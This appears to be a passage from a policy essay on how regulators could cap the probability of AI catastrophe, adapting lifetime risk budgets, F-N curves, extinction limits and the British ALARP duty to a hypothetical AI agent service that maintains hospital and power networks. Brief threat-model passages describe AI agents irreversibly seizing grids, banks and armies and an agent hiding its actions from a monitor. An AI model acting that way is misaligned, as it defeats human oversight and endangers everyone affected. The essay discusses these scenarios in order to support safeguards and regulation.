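Both the halving rule and the n(n + 1) rule allow half of the total risk in the first year, when the company knows least about how its agents behave. A 10% decline spreads the risk more evenly over the first decade, and a regulator might prefer it for a service that has a good chance of closing within 20 years.

Under any rule, a company may discover that it has already exceeded the lifetime limit. After five years under the n(n + 1) rule, it would have used five-sixths of the total. If a new analysis then showed that its agents had been ten times as dangerous as it thought, the risk over those years would have been about 8 in 1,000, or eight times the lifetime limit. The company can't undo risk it has already taken, so the regulator would have to close the service or openly adopt a higher limit. Holding back part of the total at the start would therefore be wise.

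*CENTRY* also has a result for systems that run indefinitely, but its guarantee is weaker than a lifetime limit. If the errors in its control of the system have a finite expected sum, the amount by which the estimated risks exceed their limits converges to zero. The paper cautions that violations may never stop, and that systems which keep changing can't be expected to meet this condition on the errors. A system could also satisfy the theorem while badly exceeding its limits in the first year, which may be enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

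### When the model is replaced

If every new AI model gets a new risk budget, the total risk keeps growing even when each model is replaced within months. A company might object that endless operation is irrelevant to its models, since a budget of 1 in 1,000 seems easy to divide over half a year. But suppose four developers each release three models a year, and each model uses its full budget of 1 in 1,000. If the risks are independent, the cumulative probability of an irreversible catastrophe is 11% after ten years and 70% after a century.

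A model's risk can continue after it is replaced, because some harms take years to appear. A lifetime limit on a model's risk should therefore include harm after its retirement, as the proposal for Europa does for spacecraft.

One remedy is to set a single risk budget for the service, shared by every model that runs it. If the budget is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the first model uses 0.4 in 1,000, its successor has 0.6 in 1,000 left. The company then has a reason to retire a dangerous model early, because the next model can use whatever is left of the budget. But the company could escape the limit by closing the service and opening another with the same customers.

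Attaching the budget to the developer would prevent this, although the developer could still set up a new company to get a new budget. The regulator could then count the used budget against whichever company takes over the model or the customers. A harder problem is that a careful developer may use up its budget over a long history, while a careless newcomer still has its full budget. Closing the older company could then increase the total risk.

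A fixed-term licence sets a date when the service has to stop unless the regulator renews the licence. A five-year licence with a budget of 1 in 10,000 allows an average of 1 in 50,000 a year. If the regulator always renews on the same terms, though, ten licences add up to 1 in 1,000, and an eleventh exceeds that.

At each renewal, the company can argue that only future risk matters, because the last five years have already passed without a catastrophe. This is correct as a forecast, but a regulator that accepts the argument every time can approve a series of small risks that add up to a large one over the system's lifetime.

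A licence can limit the total risk, however many times it is renewed, if each renewal cuts the allowed risk by the same fraction. The total then stays below the risk allowed in the first term divided by that fraction. For example, if the first term allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each renewal cuts it by 10%, the total stays below 1 in 1,000. If each renewal halves the risk instead, the first term can allow 1 in 2,000 under the same overall limit.

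British nuclear regulation has a weaker version of this. HSE explained in 1992 that a company wanting to run a reactor beyond an agreed period had to carry out a safety review. The review had to show that the reactor was still as safe as its designers intended, identify anything that would limit its life, and compare the reactor with modern standards. If it fell short of those standards, the company had to justify keeping it open and make whatever improvements were reasonably practicable. HSE expected each plant to close eventually, either on the regulator's orders or because further improvements cost too much. The reviews push risk down over time, but they don't guarantee that the lifetime total stays below any particular number.

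For AI, the best arrangement is probably a fixed-term licence attached to the service, with a risk budget that carries over to new models and falls at every renewal. A clean record should count for little at renewal, because a service whose true five-year risk was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 would still have a 99% chance of getting there without a catastrophe. The company should have to show what it has changed and why the change reduces risk.

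The regulator also has to be able to refuse renewal. If hospitals can't function without the agents by the time the licence expires, closing the service may be too dangerous, and renewal becomes automatic. The first licence should therefore require a plan for running those hospitals without the agents.

### Whether later harm counts for less

Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the further away they are. Discounting catastrophes in this way would largely undo a lifetime limit. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a constant hazard of 3 in 100,000 a year has a discounted total of only about 1 in 1,000, even if it continues forever. A company could then meet a discounted limit of 1 in 1,000 without ever making its service safer, even though a catastrophe would be certain eventually.

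HSE's 1992 report considered whether to discount future deaths from radiation. At a rate of 3% to 4%, preventing a death 20 years from now is worth about half as much as preventing one today. HSE found this reasonable when comparing risks to people already alive, because a cancer that develops decades after exposure takes fewer years of life than a fatal accident. It put the typical loss at 15 years for the cancer and 35 for the accident, a ratio of 0.43, close to the one-half that discounting gives.

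That justification doesn't extend to people who are not yet born. Someone killed by an accident 500 years from now loses as many years of life as someone killed by the same accident today. Yet at 3% a year, a million deaths in 500 years would count for less than one death now. HSE reported that nuclear policy did not discount health effects far in the future because doing so raised ethical problems. Since the start of civil nuclear power, the policy had been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people now. The Yucca Mountain rule doesn't meet this standard because it allows a dose more than six times higher after the first 10,000 years.

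HSE also noted that most costs and benefits of nuclear safety measures fall within the life of the plant, perhaps 40 years, so the discount rate often matters less than it might seem. The discount rate can matter more than any other input when a service has no end date.

A better reason to give the distant future slightly less weight is that humanity may not be there to suffer the harm. Ord estimates the risk of natural extinction at 1 in 10,000 a century, or about one in a million a year. If that were the only other danger, an AI service with a constant hazard of one in a billion a year would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity before a natural catastrophe did. The service could run indefinitely at that hazard and still meet the lifetime limit, but its yearly risk would have to be about 30,000 times lower than a 3% discount rate would allow.

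## Using societal-risk curves to set the size of the limit

The limits in the examples so far, such as a lifetime total of 1 in 1,000, were illustrations. A real limit has to depend on how much harm the catastrophe would do, since a risk that is tolerable for an accident with 50 deaths may be far too high for one with a million. Regulators of chemical plants and dangerous cargo relate risk to harm with an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people, plotted against N.

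### How to build and read the curve

Suppose analysts find four ways in which the network-maintenance service could kill people.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Limit from a British line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital loses its network overnight | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 300 |
| A city's ambulance dispatch fails | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
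| A region loses power in winter | 300 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| A country loses power in winter | 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

To find F for any row, the analysts add its frequency to those of all the deadlier accidents. For example, either power cut would also kill at least 20 people, so F at 20 deaths includes both of them as well as the dispatch failure. The analysts plot F against N on scales where each step is a factor of ten, because the numbers cover a wide range. The regulator draws a criterion line on the same graph, and the service fails if its curve goes above the line anywhere. This service fails because its curve is above the line at 300 deaths, although it passes at 3, 20 and 20,000.

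Checking accidents one at a time would defeat the purpose of the limit. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) warn chemical companies that these criteria cover all hazards together, so a company has to adapt them before judging a single scenario. Suppose an agent service had 20 separate ways to black out a region and kill 300 people, each expected once in 100,000 years. Each would be within the limit on its own, but together they would cause such a blackout once in 5,000 years, six times as often as the limit allows.

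### The limit that came from Canvey Island

The British line comes from a decision about the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, HSE's first report on the plants came out in 1978. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE later based a general criterion on that decision. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as everything one company runs on one site.

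This starting point is less firm than it looks. In 1988, HSE gave the 1 in 5,000 figure for Canvey for accidents with more than 1,500 casualties, though the 1,500 may include injuries. According to HSE, a government advisory committee also endorsed the Canvey limit for the transport of dangerous goods. But the committee's own line allows accidents with 500 or more deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, which is ten times the 50 deaths in the starting point.

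HSE warned that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI service that works inside thousands of hospitals and power companies is probably even less like a chemical plant than either of these. HSE still found F-N curves helpful "in the absence of much else", and the situation in AI is similar. But AI has no equivalent of the decision ministers made about Canvey. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that safety goals have to start from a level of risk that society has accepted, and finds that discussion of this level is largely missing from AI governance.

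### How steeply the limit should fall

A single point does not determine a line. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, instructions for inspectors of chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, drew one through the Canvey point with a slope of −1. On the graph's scales, this means that the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold:

F = 0.01 / N

The limit is then 1 in 1,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths. HSE set the broadly acceptable level 100 times lower. The line guided inspectors but had little legal force, since HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

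The Dutch criterion for industrial sites has a slope of −2, so the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths:

F = 0.001 / N²

The Dutch limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, which is 100 times stricter than the British limit, and 1 in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths, which is 10,000 times stricter.

With a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths stays the same along the line, so one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as 100 accidents with 10 deaths each. A steeper line gives extra weight to large accidents.

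In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), Brian Ehrhart and colleagues collected criteria from several countries. The table gives the highest frequencies that some of these criteria allow for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, along with the figure from the British line.

| Criterion | Highest yearly frequency for 1,000 or more deaths |
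|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain, Canvey point with a slope of −1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong, and an American standard for liquefied natural gas plants | 1 in 1 million |
| Belgium, industrial sites | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, industrial sites | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland, industrial sites and 100-metre sections of road tunnel | 1 in 1 billion |

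The strictest limits are 100,000 times lower than the loosest. The Swiss also have a line, reaching as low as 1 in 100 billion, below which they treat the risk as negligible. Different units explain some of the spread, because a short section of tunnel should have a lower limit than a whole transport route. But the limits for industrial sites in Hong Kong and the Netherlands still differ by a factor of 1,000. Ehrhart and colleagues accept that no mathematical model can determine which level is right. They recommended the American line for rail cargo, partly because it was in the middle of the range and a committee of experts had agreed on it.

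Hong Kong and Belgium tolerate no risk of an accident with more than 1,000 deaths. A chemical plant can comply if it stores too little hazardous material to kill that many people, or if too few people live nearby. It would be very hard to prove that a general-purpose agent with access to power grids could not cause such an accident, so the same rule would ban it. The alternative is to extend the line downwards past 1,000 deaths, which allows some risk of an accident of any size.

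### Extending the line to a million deaths and beyond

The next table extends the British criterion from its starting point of 50 deaths. The figures for a million deaths or more are extrapolations that no regulator has adopted.

| Deaths | Yearly limit with a slope of −1 | Yearly limit with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 1 in 2 trillion (5 × 10⁻¹³) |
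| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion (about 10⁻¹²) | about 10⁻²⁰ |

The slope of −1 assumes only that a million deaths in one event are at least as bad as a million deaths spread over 20,000 separate accidents. Anyone who accepts this and the Canvey criterion should want a limit of 1 in 100 million or lower for an event that kills a million people.

A slope of −2 is harder to defend for catastrophes much larger than the industrial accidents the Dutch wrote their rule for. It makes the limit 20 times stricter for 1,000 deaths, 20,000 times stricter for a million and 160 million times stricter for eight billion. The Dutch presumably did not choose the slope with billions of deaths in mind.

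A company could argue that even the slope of −1 is too strict, though the argument is much weaker for a million deaths than for 50. The Canvey criterion covers one site with the benefits of one site, and a service used by thousands of hospitals is more like an entire industry. If it were given the same allowance as 1,000 chemical sites, its limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year. The argument is reasonable for accidents with 50 deaths, because 1,000 sites exactly at the limit would have one every five years on average. But hardly any chemical site could kill a million people, so society has not accepted that risk by tolerating 1,000 sites.

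### Criterion lines and average harm

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that these lines are inconsistent and can give unreasonable conclusions. For example, the service in the first table fails because of the regional power cut, although it would kill only 0.022 people a year on average. A service whose curve followed the British line exactly, from one death up to 20,000, would pass while killing an average of 0.105 people a year, nearly five times as many.

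The inconsistency appears when two designs take on the same extra risk. Suppose design A has a 0.9 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident with 10 deaths, which is 10% below the British limit. Design B has a 1.1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths, which is 10% above the limit, so A looks better. Then suppose both designs have to use an old component that adds a 0.5 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident with 10 deaths. A is now 40% above the limit and B is still 10% above it, so B looks better.

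Evans and Verlander would instead choose the design with the lowest expected "disutility", or average harm. If harm is measured in deaths, the extra component adds the same number of expected deaths to both designs, so it cannot change which is better.

Critics can reply that average deaths leave out people's aversion to disasters. Evans and Verlander's rule could allow for this by giving each death more weight when many people die together, but someone would have to choose the weights, which is much the same problem as choosing a slope. HSE had tools that calculated both a weighted measure and plain average deaths, and came to prefer the plain average after research questioned the use of explicit weights.

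A more practical reason not to rely on average harm alone is that estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check. Suppose a company adds a feature with a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing a million people, or 0.1 deaths a year on average. It also fixes a fault in hospital software that killed one person every five years, or 0.2 a year. Average harm falls, so the changes pass a rule based on the average, although the new risk is ten times the extrapolated limit for a million deaths. The company can check its hospital figure against records, but if its estimate for the new feature is 100 times too low, the feature's true average is 10 deaths a year and nobody is likely to find out before the catastrophe. A regulator could therefore use average harm to compare designs but keep a separate limit on the frequency of the largest events.

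### Limits proposed for human extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested a limit for extinction without using an F-N curve. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In a Munich talk described in The New World's *Germansplaining*, he gave a similar limit of 1 in 100 million, which he compared to the risk from an asteroid, but the figure for a meltdown was 1 in a million. America's goal for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is looser than both meltdown figures.

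Russell's limit also falls slowly as the harm grows. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many, but his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown. With a slope of −1, it would be eight million times lower. The exact figure matters less for his main purpose, which is to show how far AI companies are from any sensible limit. Some of their leaders have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Those estimates have no stated period and Russell's limit is yearly, so it is unclear how many times too high they are.

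Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people speculated that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One group of physicists also used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the risk over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and described this as safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied that bound by the world's population at the time, six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. Since people are generally averse to risk, he argues, a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad.

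Kent then compared the collider with British policy on radioactive waste, which he summarizes as rejecting any annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaling this up to everyone alive gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and he thinks the acceptable risk should be well below that. His calculation is equivalent to drawing a line with a slope of −1 from a point 2,000 times stricter than Canvey. Kent also considered future generations. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would be ten million times lower, at 10⁻²² a year.

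| Basis | Yearly limit for extinction | Expected deaths a year among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's looser figure | 10⁻⁸ | 80 |
| Russell's stricter figure | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| Canvey point, slope of −1 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
| Canvey point, slope of −2 | about 10⁻²⁰ | less than a billionth |
| Kent, with future generations | 10⁻²² | less than a trillionth |

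The limits differ by a factor of 10¹⁴, so they don't establish a single number. Even the loosest, Russell's 1 in 100 million a year, is demanding. It allows the network-maintenance service, which takes two million actions a day, an average risk of only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per action.

Russell's comparison with asteroids resembles what Kent calls the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent isn't persuaded, because nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more people die naturally. The limit also depends on which natural dangers the test includes. Ord estimates the extinction risk from all of them together at about 1 in a million a year, which would make the limit 1,000 times looser.

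Some critics told Kent that such strict limits would halt progress. He answered that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could almost certainly have tightened the collider bound greatly. His answer is less convincing for AI, because AI developers have nothing comparable to the well-tested theory and billions of years of natural collisions that physicists could cite. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ might therefore amount to a ban for now.

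Kent also wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suspected Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

### Catastrophes that a death count misses

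An F-N curve hardly distinguishes extinction from a disaster that leaves survivors. With a slope of −1, the limit for eight billion deaths is only an eighth lower than the limit for seven billion, although a billion survivors could rebuild and have descendants. How much that difference matters depends on how much weight future generations deserve. Kent found too little public debate to know what most people think about this, and HSE noted that there were no generally agreed weights for harm that irreversibly affects future generations.

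A permanent loss of human control over AI might not appear on the curve. Suppose AI agents irreversibly took over power grids, banks and armies but kept everyone alive. The number of deaths would be zero, so the criterion line would permit this at any frequency. Even if many people died later, regulators would have had to prevent those deaths before the loss of control, because they could not enforce anything afterwards.

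Regulators can put other harms on the horizontal axis. The American standard for natural gas plants has a second F-N graph, which counts people who suffer irreversible harm. Permanent loss of control has no obvious quantity to plot, so it is better treated as an event, like the acquisition of a biological weapon in Koessler and colleagues' example. It therefore needs its own limit. Russell made a similar proposal in Munich, saying that developers should have to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. He also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence".

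A limit for extinction can provide a ceiling for the limit on permanent loss of control. If analysts thought that a permanent loss of control had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to extinction, an extinction limit of 1 in 100 million a year would allow a loss of control with a probability of at most 1 in 10 million a year. The right limit is probably lower, because this calculation ignores the harm from losses of control that don't lead to extinction. Like other irreversible catastrophes, a permanent loss of control would also need a lifetime cap on its probability.

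## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

A limit on catastrophe probability gives a company no reason to do better than the limit requires. Suppose the network-maintenance service just meets its limit, and its engineers then find a cheap change that would halve the remaining risk. Under a limit alone, the company could ignore it. British safety law adds a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under that duty, the company would have to make the change unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

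### From a mining accident to three regions

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of underground road gave way. The mine's owner had a defence if preventing the danger was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The defence succeeds only if the owner shows a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

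The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 imposes general duties on employers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats that phrase as equivalent to ALARP. The test has less legal support than its influence suggests. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion is gross.

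HSE sorts risks into three regions. For individual risk, it suggests these boundaries:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those levels and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate, and keep reviewing it |
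| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the controls and take any further measure that is reasonably practicable |

The limit is stricter for the public than for workers because others impose the risk on the public. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the risk of death for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. For most industries, the duty to keep reducing risk therefore matters more than the upper limit.

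The legal duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable applies however low the risk already is, although HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) allows inspectors to leave a company alone if its risk is broadly acceptable and more work would achieve little.

A limit on individual risk would permit far too much risk of AI catastrophe, so the upper boundary has to come from a limit on societal risk, such as a line on an F-N curve. The ALARP duty then applies below that boundary.

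The framework is still in use. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001, but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

### What a safeguard is worth

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, reduces the test to a ratio. A company can leave out a safeguard if the safeguard's cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, it suggested 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. ONR still takes 10 as its starting point for high risks, though neither regulator has a formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate.

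Analysts express the benefit in money using a "value of preventing a fatality". HSE used £1 million in 2001, and HSE guidance for chemical sites later gave £1.65 million as the 2008 figure. Here we use a round £2 million. This means that an average person would pay about £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, not that a human life has a price of £2 million.

Suppose a safeguard would cut an AI service's yearly catastrophe probability from 10 in a million to 5 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the safeguard prevents five deaths a year on average, which is worth £10 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must adopt it if it costs up to £100 million a year.

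| Deaths in the catastrophe | Average deaths prevented per year | Yearly benefit | Highest yearly cost the company must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 million | 5 | £10 million | £100 million |
| 8 billion | 40,000 | £80 billion | £800 billion |

The last figure is roughly 1% of the world's yearly economic output. If the safeguard costs £500 million a year, the company can refuse it when a million lives are at stake, but not when everyone's life is, because the cost is then less than 1% of the benefit.

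Even a small chance of the worst outcome largely determines the result. If 1% of these catastrophes would kill eight billion people and the rest would kill a million, the average toll is about 81 million. The yearly benefit is then £810 million, and the company has to spend up to £8.1 billion. Almost 99% of that benefit comes from the worst 1% of cases, so the company and the regulator would mostly be arguing about that 1% estimate, with no data on either side.

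The period of the calculation also matters, because many safeguards cost a lot to build and little to run. HSE adds up costs and benefits over an appraisal period, such as ten years, and in effect discounts safety benefits at 1.5% a year. At that rate, a benefit of £10 million a year is worth about £92 million over ten years and £172 million over twenty. If a company must spend up to ten times the benefit, it can refuse a safeguard that costs £1.5 billion to build and nothing to run on a ten-year calculation, but not on a twenty-year one. A company that plans to run its service indefinitely should not be able to avoid the safeguard by choosing a short period. Nor should it be able to refuse because it will replace the current model in six months, if the safeguard would also work on the next model.

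A more basic problem with the example is that HSE normally uses cost-benefit analysis only in the tolerable region, and the service would probably fall outside it. Extending the British F-N line to a million deaths gave a limit of 1 in 100 million a year. The service's risk would be 1,000 times that limit without the safeguard and 500 times with it. By that standard, the company would have to cut the risk much further or close the service. The £100 million ceiling applies only if the regulator has already decided to tolerate a far higher risk, so the ALARP test can't replace a limit.

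### Parts of the duty that suit AI

The burden of proof is probably the most useful part of ALARP for AI. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE had operators answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" For the network-maintenance company, further measures might include separate passwords for each customer, human approval for commands that affect a power grid, and a delay before an update reaches every copy. The company would have to adopt each measure or justify leaving it out, without the regulator first having to prove that the agents were dangerous.

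This helps when nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe well. Suppose the approval step costs £100,000 a year and the catastrophe would kill a million people. With a factor of 10, the step is compulsory if it lowers the yearly probability by at least 5 in a billion. To avoid the step, the company would need to show that the reduction is smaller, which would be very difficult if grid commands could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

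HSE also expects precautions however short the exposure. If good practice requires a guard over a machine's moving parts, the guard must be there even if the machine runs for only a few minutes. Similarly, a developer should isolate and monitor an agent even during a five-minute test, because the agent could do irreversible harm in that time. HSE allows some flexibility, for example when emergency services take a normally intolerable risk for a short time to save lives. A hospital under cyberattack might have a similar reason to give an agent unusual access for an hour.

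A tolerable risk also requires periodic review, since better safeguards may appear or existing ones may become cheaper. HSE accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may cost too much. That argument is weaker for a company that can update 20,000 copies of an AI system overnight. The company should review the risk whenever it introduces a new model, grants new permissions or sees a large increase in use, because a fixed five-year interval could span several generations of models.

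Reviews can also lead to weaker controls. If sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought, HSE lets the controls be relaxed as long as the risk is still ALARP. An AI company that wanted to remove an expensive monitor would need better evidence than a year without a catastrophe, because a clean record is weak evidence here, just as it is when a licence comes up for renewal.

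### Good practice, estimates and costs

Most British employers never calculate a disproportion factor. Inspectors compare employers' precautions with relevant good practice, the standards HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. They assume that someone balanced cost against risk when each standard was adopted.

AI has few such standards. HSE applies the duty to AI in the workplace, but says benchmarks are still developing and hopes AI risk will eventually be "no longer novel". Until then, companies have to follow whatever good practice fits and justify the rest from first principles.

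AI developers' own safety policies would not automatically set the standard for what is reasonably practicable. HSE tells inspectors not to enforce a high standard just because a few companies have adopted it, and it lets a company drop a voluntary standard that exceeds what ALARP requires. Until a regulator had evaluated a careful developer's policy, it would therefore not bind that developer or its competitors. Where an accident could harm many people, HSE may require more than good practice, even if the whole industry follows it. In such cases, HSE also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. For an AI agent, this would favour a network connection that physically can't carry commands to the grid over a calculation that the model is unlikely to send one.

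Poor risk estimates are a more serious obstacle. If the probabilities in the safeguard example were 100 times too low, the company would have to accept a cost of up to £10 billion a year instead of £100 million. HSE wants companies to test how such changes affect their conclusions, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument that a risk is ALARP. When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on its consequences. This approach works for a chemical leak with limited effects, but if the consequence is extinction, it could justify safeguards at almost any price.

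Some AI risks may not suit numerical estimates. ONR does not use the tolerability framework for nuclear security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans attacks deliberately. It relies on the state's assessment of threats and on how attractive and vulnerable each target is. Criminals who misuse an agent are adversaries of this kind, and an agent that hides its actions from a monitor arguably is too. The cost-benefit test is more credible for accidents such as a faulty update.

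Chemical inspectors can also put an upper bound on the harm. HSE had them estimate the largest number of people an accident at a site could kill, which depends on what the site stores and how many people live nearby. A general-purpose agent has no comparable bound. If a safeguard would lower the yearly probability of extinction by only one in a billion, the benefit is £16 million a year, so the company must accept a cost of up to £160 million a year. An imaginative engineer could propose hundreds of such safeguards.

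HSE keeps the list manageable by normally considering only "reasonably foreseeable" causes of harm. It makes exceptions for causes that could have extreme consequences, such as a severe earthquake at a major chemical site. An AI regulator could publish the scenarios and death tolls that every developer has to use. People could still dispute those choices, but a company could not reduce its duty by assuming a smaller catastrophe.

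The regulator also has to check what safeguards cost. HSE counts only unavoidable costs, so a company can't claim the cost of a "deluxe" measure if a standard one works equally well, and the company must subtract savings such as those from fewer breakdowns. For chemical sites, HSE commissioned databases of safety measures and their costs, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows how much computing a monitor needs or how much it slows the agents down. If the developer must adopt a safeguard that costs up to £100 million a year, it could avoid adopting one that costs £80 million by reporting £120 million.

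HSE board minutes (2026) record confidence that inspectors can assess how employers manage risk where AI is used. Auditing a leading developer's computing costs would require different skills. A regulator could start by comparing several developers' figures and running its own trials of the safeguards.

### Whether competition counts as a cost

If a developer objected that a safeguard would delay its next agent by six months while a rival took its customers, HSE's rules would let it count what it spends on installing, running and maintaining the safeguard, and any productivity it loses as a direct result. It could not argue that it was unable to afford the safeguard, because HSE wants all companies to face the same requirements.

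HSE does not specifically mention customers lost to rivals. But when it subtracts a safeguard's savings from its cost, it leaves out reputational gains and the profits from selling extra output, so it would be consistent to leave out the corresponding losses too. HSE also generally bases costs on the economic resources a measure uses, and a sale that moves from one developer to another uses no resources.

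The developer has a better argument against the safeguard if the rival is more dangerous. Suppose the developer's service has a yearly catastrophe probability of 10 in a million, and the safeguard would halve it. Because the safeguard makes the agents slower, half the customers leave for a rival whose agents are three times as dangerous as the developer's were without the safeguard. The remaining customers account for 2.5 in a million and those who left for 15 in a million, so the total rises from 10 to 17.5 in a million.

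In a similar case that HSE considers, higher rail fares might push some travellers into cars, which are less safe. The train operator does not have to take this into account because it can't control how people choose to travel, but the government can consider such effects. By the same reasoning, the developer could not use its rival's recklessness as a defence. The regulator should make the rival reduce its risk too, and if both reached the developer's new standard, the total would fall to 5 in a million. If the rival operates from a country beyond the regulator's reach, the government has to decide whether the safeguard still makes people safer overall.

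### Europe's "judged to be acceptable"

The European Union's AI Act has no ALARP test. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including some that help run electricity supplies, to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". They must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, and in practice the provider makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

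Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, examined earlier drafts of this rule. The European Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and disproportionate to the Act's aims. Some further safeguard is nearly always possible, so a provider might never be able to stop adding them. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which required the residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Drawing on negligence law and the rules for medical devices, they argued for weighing the risk against the burden of further precautions and the benefits of the system. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say, because the decision depends on values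 as well as engineering.

The final Act kept the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably". The rule can therefore be read strictly, so that cost is no excuse for leaving out a feasible safeguard. It can also be read more leniently, because it uses the word "acceptable" and another clause confines it to risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. The strict reading requires more than ALARP, since the provider would have to install the £500 million safeguard even if only a million lives were at stake. The lenient reading requires less, since a provider that judged its risk acceptable could refuse a £1,000 safeguard that ALARP would probably require.

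*"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, from the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, objected that the British test weakened the duty EU law placed on employers. The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice over the clause and lost in 2007 because it had not proved its case. Britain kept its test, but the ruling did not impose it on the rest of Europe.

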